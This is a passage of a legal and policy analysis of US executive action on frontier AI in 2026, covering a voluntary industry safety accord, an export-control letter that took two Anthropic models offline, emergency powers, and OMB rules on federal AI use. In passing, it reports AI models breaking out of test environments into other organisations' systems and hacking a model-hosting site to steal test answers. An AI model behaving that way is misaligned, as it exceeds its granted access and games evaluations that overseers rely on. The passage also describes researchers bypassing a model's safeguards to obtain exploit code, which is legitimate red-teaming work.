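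The order requires nothing of developers and sets no penalty, so an official who keeps writing "AI" risks only the president's disapproval. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found that some agencies were still using the old term in early December.

### The Joint Commitment, clause by clause

Trump signed the Joint Commitment at the White House later the same day. The other signatories were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk. Some reports call the commitment the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a series of incidents in which models got out of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that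 Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The document opens with the principle that each company is answerable for the safety of what it builds and should earn the trust of its customers and the public. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have processes for fixing problems promptly. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording, including the "four layers of controls and audits" at its centre:

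1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
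3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. The last clause states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ..." but the signatories commit to the steps whether or not that happens.

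Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The word "mandates", which the Webindia123 report uses for the four layers, is therefore too strong. The clauses set no deadline, name no regulator and provide no penalty. They also place no obligation on the government, even though the president signed the agreement.

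An external auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" is judging the company only against its own plan, so a company with a lax plan could pass by following it. None of the layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or keep it from the public. The board committee may be more useful. Basu describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard directly from the safety team could have received those warnings without going through the executives, though the directors would still have had to act on them.

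The promise to meet regularly also raises an antitrust problem. Competitors that agree to limit what they sell, or when, may breach antitrust law, and a president's signature does not exempt them. Agreeing on how to run an audit is fairly safe, but agreeing to delay new models would be much riskier. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, one of the few sections of the Act that do not expire, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies. It gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a formal procedure. The Joint Commitment does not appear to use it.

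### Comparison with the promises of July 2023

Biden had also begun with voluntary promises. On July 21, 2023, he announced commitments from seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists. That September, the White House (2023) announced that eight more companies, including Nvidia, had joined. The table compares the Joint Commitment with the July text, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) preserves.

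| Subject | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and the president |
| Testing | Internal and external red-team tests before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts test the models | An outside auditor checks the company's controls |
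| Theft of model weights | Safeguards against hackers and insiders | No specific promise |
| Who learns the results | The public, through reports on each model's abilities and limits; governments and other companies, through information sharing | A committee of the company's board |
| Other promises | Labels for AI-generated sound and images; research on bias and privacy; work on problems such as climate change and cancer | Regular meetings on safety standards |
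| Relation to law | In effect until regulations cover the same ground | Legislation "may make sense" over time |

The 2023 text offers the public more, including a promise to publish the results of adversarial testing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted. The Joint Commitment is shorter, focuses more on severe risks, and includes more about who inside a company is responsible. Neither document provides a penalty.

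Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their 2023 commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Disclosure is an imperfect measure, since a company may guard its weights well and reveal little about how, but outsiders had no better one because the 2023 commitments didn't assign anyone to check compliance. The Joint Commitment assigns that task to auditors but doesn't make their findings public.

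### How a voluntary promise can gain force

The Joint Commitment is probably not a contract, because the government gave the companies nothing in return and Trump's description of it as morally binding suggests that no one intended a court to enforce it. Buyers could still make its promises binding by writing them into their own contracts. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model, for example, could require the annual external audit, then end the deal or claim damages if the developer skipped it. Federal agencies could do the same within procurement law, and a contractor that knowingly claimed payment while lying about an important condition could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the Joint Commitment makes its terms a condition of federal contracts, so for now this depends on individual buyers. The framework may also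 lead to contracts that mostly bind the government, since the order requires confidentiality and intellectual-property protections for any model that a developer lends.

Market expectation is a looser constraint. If most large developers hire auditors, customers, insurers and investors may start to treat a developer without one as a bad risk. Courts may also consider the practice, because what is common in an industry is evidence, though not conclusive, of what reasonable care requires. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried them. Similarly, an AI company that adopted all four layers could still lose a negligence case if the layers were plainly inadequate.

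Competition limits which safety measures the market will support. Audits are cheap for companies of this size, but a delay could make a developer lose its lead. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. Alarmed AI companies then asked the government for neutral guidance, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals. They wanted someone to verify that every company was following the same rules at the same time, but the Joint Commitment gives nobody that role.

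Deception law offers a more direct remedy, but only for certain promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects a purchase. "An independent firm audits our safety controls" is specific enough to be proved false, while "We have robust internal controls" is much harder to disprove. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must obtain an order and then show that the company violated it. The commission may also have little interest in suing over a pledge that the president presented as self-policing. State attorneys general, who do not answer to the president, can enforce their own states' consumer-protection laws.

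Investors can also sue. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia all have publicly traded shares, and Basu mentions a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning protects a company against some claims, but it would not protect one that told investors an auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place.

Fear of harsher action probably does more to secure cooperation than any of these. A developer deciding whether to show the NSA a new model knows, without being reminded, that the government sent Anthropic an export-control letter in June and had earlier designated it a supply-chain risk. The Joint Commitment's reference to future laws adds a milder threat, but it becomes less credible each time a bill stalls in Congress, as one did in the Senate on the day of the signing.

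Fear is also the least accountable of the four routes. A company that complies with an informal request usually has no final agency decision to challenge in court, and the public may not find out what officials asked for. But in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles with hints of prosecution, because the supposedly voluntary scheme was really censorship. A threatened AI developer could cite that case, but it would have to prove the threat, and courts have not settled how far releasing a model counts as speech.

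### Why ask, when Congress could order?

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to its speed. Biden's officials spent more than a year on a reporting rule and left office without finishing it, while Trump gave his officials 60 days to design the framework. A voluntary scheme needs no clear authority from Congress, so a court is unlikely to strike it down under the major questions doctrine. The parties can revise it when the technology changes. Companies may also be more candid about a dangerous flaw when disclosing it does not mean admitting a violation, and the government can share classified warnings in return. Small developers also avoid the legal expense of complying with a rule written for a company the size of Google.

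The administration has embraced these arguments. Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

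Amodei signed the same document and told reporters that it was only "a start". Basu describes him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, so his signature is not evidence that he thinks self-policing is enough. A voluntary scheme works best on companies that already want to take part. The six signatories cannot bind other developers, and any of the six can leave. Asking may well work better than ordering when companies are willing to share information, for example by giving early access to a model so that banks can patch their software. But asking is a weak way to get a company to do something that hurts its business, such as holding back a finished model while its rivals release theirs.

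### The NSA's request on cryptography

In early December 2026 the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and state secrets. The reported request also included limiting further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026) summarises the New York Times's account. The companies had themselves told the government about weaknesses they had found.

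Anthropic and OpenAI replied publicly on December 5, 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, writing that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. It is unclear whether they took these precautions because of the request.

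The NSA has some experience of this. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency had no general power to stop private researchers, and it still has none. But it has influence over these two companies, because its director decides which models are covered under Executive Order 14409, and a developer that refuses one request may soon need the agency's cooperation on something else. That influence was evidently not enough to get the companies to promise publicly to stop.

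The companies may have had good reasons to refuse. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). Her objection would apply equally to a binding order, because even if the government could compel two American companies to stop looking for weaknesses, researchers elsewhere could still find them.

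## Can the executive use existing statutes to halt a model?

The executive has done this once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control statute to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it took both models offline for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. No court is known to have decided whether the restriction was lawful, and there are good reasons to think most of it was unlawful.

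### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, in a report the Miami Herald published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

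At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get a licence to export either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg. The restriction included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats these as exports to that person's country. Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, but an engineer on a work visa is, so the restriction also covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

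Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or activity and requires no public rulemaking. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often as a first step towards a public rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

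Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", which the law allowed if the letter was valid. Section 4819 of the Export Control Reform Act (GovInfo) makes it unlawful to violate an order issued under the Act, and an individual who does so wilfully can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. That evening, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

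On June 26, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), citing the letter, reported that Fable 5 remained subject to the controls and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) gives the same start and end dates for the controls.

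The withdrawal came with conditions. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in his final letter: Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick set no criteria for that decision and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal. Publicly, he said only that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

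### The dispute over the safeguards

The trigger was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The administration considered the bypass grave, and David Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, as summarised in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official also said the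 model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless requests more often.

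If Anthropic's tests are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreign spies achieved little, because they could have got the same help from Kimi. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and officials could reasonably worry that someone who had got past the safeguards once would do so again with a worse result. The government has published no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing body, which was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that body tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That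 account is hard to reconcile with an emergency that gave the company only 90 minutes.

### The two legal grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch broad power over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it never expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Lutnick relied on one section of the Act and one section of its regulations, both described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

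Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act requires the secretary to control the export of emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which appears to describe what Lutnick did. But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several agencies must take part in identifying the technology, they must consider whether a control would work and how it would affect American development of the technology, and the public must have a chance to comment.

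Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so it could hardly have been through that process. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter whether the department had followed the process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The department might answer that in 2018 it asked for public comments on artificial intelligence as a possible field for new controls, but asking about a whole field falls well short of identifying a technology within it. It might also argue, with some force, that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for a comment period. However, Congress may have meant interim controls to fill the gap between identifying a technology and publishing the full rule.

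Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need the interagency review that licence applications go through. That may be true in general, but section 4817 has its own interagency requirement. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the section 4817 power, so there is no earlier practice to support a looser reading.

The other ground was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security added in January 2021 through its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item is going to a military-intelligence user in one of a few listed countries. The countries listed in the bureau's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. The bureau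 can also tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with such a user.

Section 744.22 helps the government more than section 4817 does, because it applies to any item subject to the export regulations, whether or not anyone has identified it as an emerging technology. Mayer Brown also thinks that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. The problem is scope, because Lutnick used a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries to restrict a hospital in France and an Anthropic engineer from Canada. The government could say that a Russian agent can open an account from Paris as easily as from Moscow. That would be a reason to make Anthropic check its customers carefully, but it does little to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner.

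### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if both grounds were sound, they would cover only exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. If a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question and gets an answer, the government has to identify something that Anthropic exported. It could point to the model's weights, the answer, or the use of the running model.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model, so sending them to a foreign company is much like sending it a blueprint. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the export-control list, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

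The user in Toronto never receives the weights, though, because they stay on the servers that run the model. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with them. Rozenshtein points out that the company might need those engineers to fix the flaw that worried the government.

The model's answer does reach the user. Under the regulations, "technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use an item that the regulations control, and Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory comes closest to what the government feared, but it covers very few of the things people ask a model for. It might cover a working exploit, for example, but not a translated menu. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers,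 which the two sides disputed.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, raises two more objections to the theory. First, Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without mentioning their answers or naming any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Second, an answer does not exist until someone asks for it, and the bureau said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it.

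Lutnick restricted use of the running model, a restriction that conflicts with the department's own past statements. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the provider does not hand over technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and reads a reply, and sees neither the weights nor the code. Companies across the industry have relied on the opinions, and all three were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the letter at the end of June.

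The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. If enough answers let a rival copy part of the model, giving the rival access might slowly hand over the technology.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An engineer can, with effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign person inside the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that if the chance of laborious copying does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it should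 not make a chat with a model one either.

The comparison is good but not perfect, because the bureau expressly excluded object code and has never done so for AI models. A stronger point against the government is that distillation takes a great many questions. The department could therefore have required Anthropic to limit or investigate heavy users, and it didn't need to cut off ordinary users, such as someone asking for help with a spreadsheet.

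A court would also have to decide how much weight to give the department's view. *Loper Bright* concerns statutes, so judges may still defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), however, they do so only if the text is truly ambiguous and the agency's reading reflects its considered judgement. A reading that takes companies by surprise usually gets no deference. A private letter that contradicted three published opinions would probably fail that test.

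Rozenshtein's article and the Harvard essay appear to disagree, but both support roughly the conclusion that the department can probably stop a developer from sending a model's weights abroad, but under the regulations as they stood in June it probably could not ban foreigners from using the model. Rozenshtein wrote that there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the letter, but he was comparing it with the government's attempt to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he considered legally dubious. He also wrote before the text of the letter was public, and thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

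The department could improve its position by amending the regulations. The Act defines "export" to include transmitting an item out of the country "in any manner". A published rule applying that definition to AI models would at least give companies warning, though judges would still decide whether the rule reflected the best reading of the statute.

None of these theories would let the department stop Americans from using a model in the United States. Fable 5 became unavailable there only because Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality on short notice. HSF Kramer noted that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can sort its users by nationality could comply with the same letter and keep serving Americans, so export controls may be less effective at halting the next model than they were at halting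 this one.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the November chip rule

In January 2026, five months before the letter, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that the Commerce Department could regulate foreigners' remote access to export-controlled technology. It addresses a gap in the controls on AI chips. A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced Nvidia processor can rent time on one in another country, and only data crosses the Chinese border.

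Rozenshtein thinks the House passed the bill because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreign use of American software over the internet. Mayer Brown goes further and reads the bill as lawmakers' judgement that the department lacks the power, which Lutnick seems to have assumed he already had. The House vote is useful evidence, but a court would not treat it as decisive. Only one chamber had acted, legislators sometimes pass a bill merely to remove a doubt, and judges are wary of using one Congress's views to interpret a statute passed by another. Under Jackson's categories from the steel case, Congress had not denied the president this power. If the Senate debated the bill and voted it down, that would look more like a denial.

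If the bill became law, the department could regulate remote access to a controlled item. To justify the June letter, it would still need to show that Fable 5 was a controlled item and explain why a concern about military intelligence in a few countries warranted a worldwide ban.

The department found a way to restrict rented chips without the bill. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19 requires companies to get licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster (November 2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Because the licence requirement applies to the chip, a physical product shipped to a data centre, the department does not have to claim that renting out a computer is an export. It only has to claim that it may consider what the buyer will do with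 the hardware, which export law has allowed for decades.

This makes the chip rule much easier to defend in court than the letter to Anthropic. The rule is also public and applies to every company that makes the same kind of sale, so a business can find out in advance whether it needs a licence. But the same approach would not have worked on Fable 5, because no hardware leaves the country when a model runs on chips in Virginia. The department would again have to argue that the questions and answers are exports.

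### Could emergency powers do better?

IEEPA, the statute from the tariff case, has one clear advantage over the export regulations, which is that the government would not have to call a conversation with a model an "export." The statute instead covers dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to ban Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia.

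*Learning Resources* limits the president's power to halt a model less than it might seem to, because an order that stopped foreigners from using a model could rely on the verbs "block" and "prohibit" instead of "regulate". The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine might still object to a president using a 1977 law to shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users, but they would need two more votes for a majority.

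The president would also need a suitable emergency. One candidate is the emergency Trump declared in Executive Order 13873 of 2019 over threats to American information technology. The Harvard essay considers it a poor fit, because the order targets technology entering the country from foreign adversaries, while the worry about Fable 5 was access from abroad. A president could instead declare a new emergency.

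But no president can remove IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials". Since 1988, Congress has barred presidents from using the statute to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of publications, films, photographs and other such materials in any format. In 2020 Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the ban, partly because the app carries informational materials.

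Most of what Fable 5 produces is text, so a foreign customer would have a serious argument that the exemption protects it. The government could reply that the Treasury has long read the exemption as covering only works that already exist, and a model's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. After *Loper Bright*, however, a judge would not have to accept the Treasury's reading. The government could also reply that the exemption leaves out certain material subject to other export controls, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. Emergency powers could probably support an order denying named hostile governments and their companies access to a dangerous model. A worldwide ban on chatting with such a model would face much the same objections as the TikTok ban.

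Congress had the power to do what the president could not do alone about TikTok. In 2024 it passed a statute that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025.

### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers did. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, and it could get its models back sooner by negotiating.

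Legion LegalTech is a small company in San Jose, California, that makes software for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal district court in Washington to have the directive set aside, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. It also planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have barred the government from enforcing the directive during the case. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and it invoked the exemption for informational materials.

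The government withdrew the controls a week later, while the case was pending. This gave Legion most of what it had asked the court for, and judges normally dismiss a case as moot once the challenged order is gone. Legion could respond that Lutnick had expressly kept the right to bring the controls back. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the no-fly list even though the government had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off.

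A company would also find it hard to challenge such a letter in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts set aside unlawful agency actions. The company could still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers. The second kind of claim rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court compared it in 2025 to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

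The department could therefore send another letter based on a strained reading of the statute and withdraw it before any judge rules. MeriTalk (2026) reported that in July the Congressional Research Service gave Congress several options for responding to the government's disputes with Anthropic, including waiting for the courts to decide whether the administration's actions were legal. On export controls, that decision could take a long time.

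### What the letter changed

The government now backs the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 with the threat of another letter. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next frontier developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer stays outside the framework. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing requirement, but Kessler was describing a licence requirement that would come under a different law if a developer stayed out.

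OpenAI had already limited a release at the government's request, with no known letter or order. On June 26, the day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step", and Axios reported that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. Such a request avoids every legal question about weights, answers and remote access, because a company that agrees to it has no order to challenge.

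Anthropic objected to how the government acted. In its June 12 statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed in an essay that the government be able to block a frontier model if third-party assessments showed that its risks were unacceptable, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the controls ended, the company again called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

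Anthropic has asked for a law that could be used to stop its own products. This is unusual for a company, but Anthropic has something to gain, because equal rules would bind its rivals and a large developer can afford the assessments more easily than a small one. Sacks kept a licensing regime out of Executive Order 14409 because he feared that the biggest laboratories would end up controlling it. His concern is reasonable, but the June letter also imposed a licensing requirement, which applied to only one company and had no published standard for meeting it.

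## Do presidential directives bind federal agencies, and how reliably are they carried out?

A president has much stronger legal authority to direct how the government uses and buys AI than to tell companies what they may release. Federal officials work for the president, so a lawful order binds them even if no statute mentions AI. But agencies have often carried out AI directives late or incompletely, and outsiders often cannot tell whether agencies have complied.

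The president's position is strong because the government is acting as an employer and a customer. If the president tells veterans' hospitals to test an AI tool before doctors rely on it, no company loses a legal right, and a developer that dislikes a purchasing condition can turn down the contract. Congress has reinforced this power with a 1949 statute that lets the president set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, and two recent statutes that require the White House budget office (OMB) to make policy on AI. A president who relies on these statutes acts with Congress's authorisation, which is when presidential power is greatest under Justice Jackson's framework.

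The policy still has to concern the government's own business. In 2021 President Biden used the 1949 statute to require federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. Three federal appeals courts blocked the rule for parties that had sued, largely because the judges saw it as a public-health measure with too little connection to purchasing. A fourth upheld it. A president who refused to buy anything from companies that train very large models would invite the same objection. Requiring a developer to test the model the government is buying would be much easier to defend.

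### Three memoranda from the budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes most of the detailed rules. In its reply to comments on a Biden-era memorandum, OMB (2024) claimed a longstanding power to make "binding government-wide policies" on information technology. Some commenters had asked it to add consequences for agencies that ignored the memorandum.

In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) set the current rules for agencies' own use of AI. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, their access to services such as housing or credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. A program whose score largely determines whether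 someone keeps a disability benefit qualifies, even if an official signs the decision. OMB presumes that some uses, including medical diagnosis and the identification of criminal suspects, are high-impact, but an agency official can rebut the presumption in writing.

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

1. test the system before deployment, with a plan for reducing the risks
2. complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews, and which the official accepting the risk signs
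3. monitor the system for declining performance and harmful effects
4. train the people who operate it
5. keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document their compliance. The memorandum's main sanction is that an agency must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

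Agencies can avoid M-25-21's safeguards in two ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, reconsider it every year, and normally publish a summary. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them, though M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length. The officer who decides whether to relax the safeguards is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so has a reason to want the system running.

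These practices protect people from the government's misuse of AI but provide little information about how dangerous a frontier model is. An agency could thoroughly test a chatbot for errors in benefits letters without learning whether the chatbot could help someone design a pathogen. An agency that has no access to the model itself may simply send it questions and study the answers.

A companion memorandum of the same date, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers purchases. It applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from September 30, 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. If an agency buys a language model to summarise case files, for example, the contract must let it test the model regularly, and the developer must allow enough access and time for an independent evaluation. The agency should keep its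 test data from the developer so that the developer can't train the model to pass the tests. The contract must also bar the developer from using the agency's non-public data to train commercial models without explicit consent, and must make it practical for the agency to switch to a competitor. OMB encourages agencies, but does not require them, to make developers restore the old version if an update performs badly.

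The third memorandum, M-26-04, carries out Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In the memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to put two principles into every new contract for a language model. The model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. OMB sets no test or score for neutrality. Agencies must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and evaluations, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask about safety filters, adversarial testing and changes the developer made to satisfy foreign regulators.

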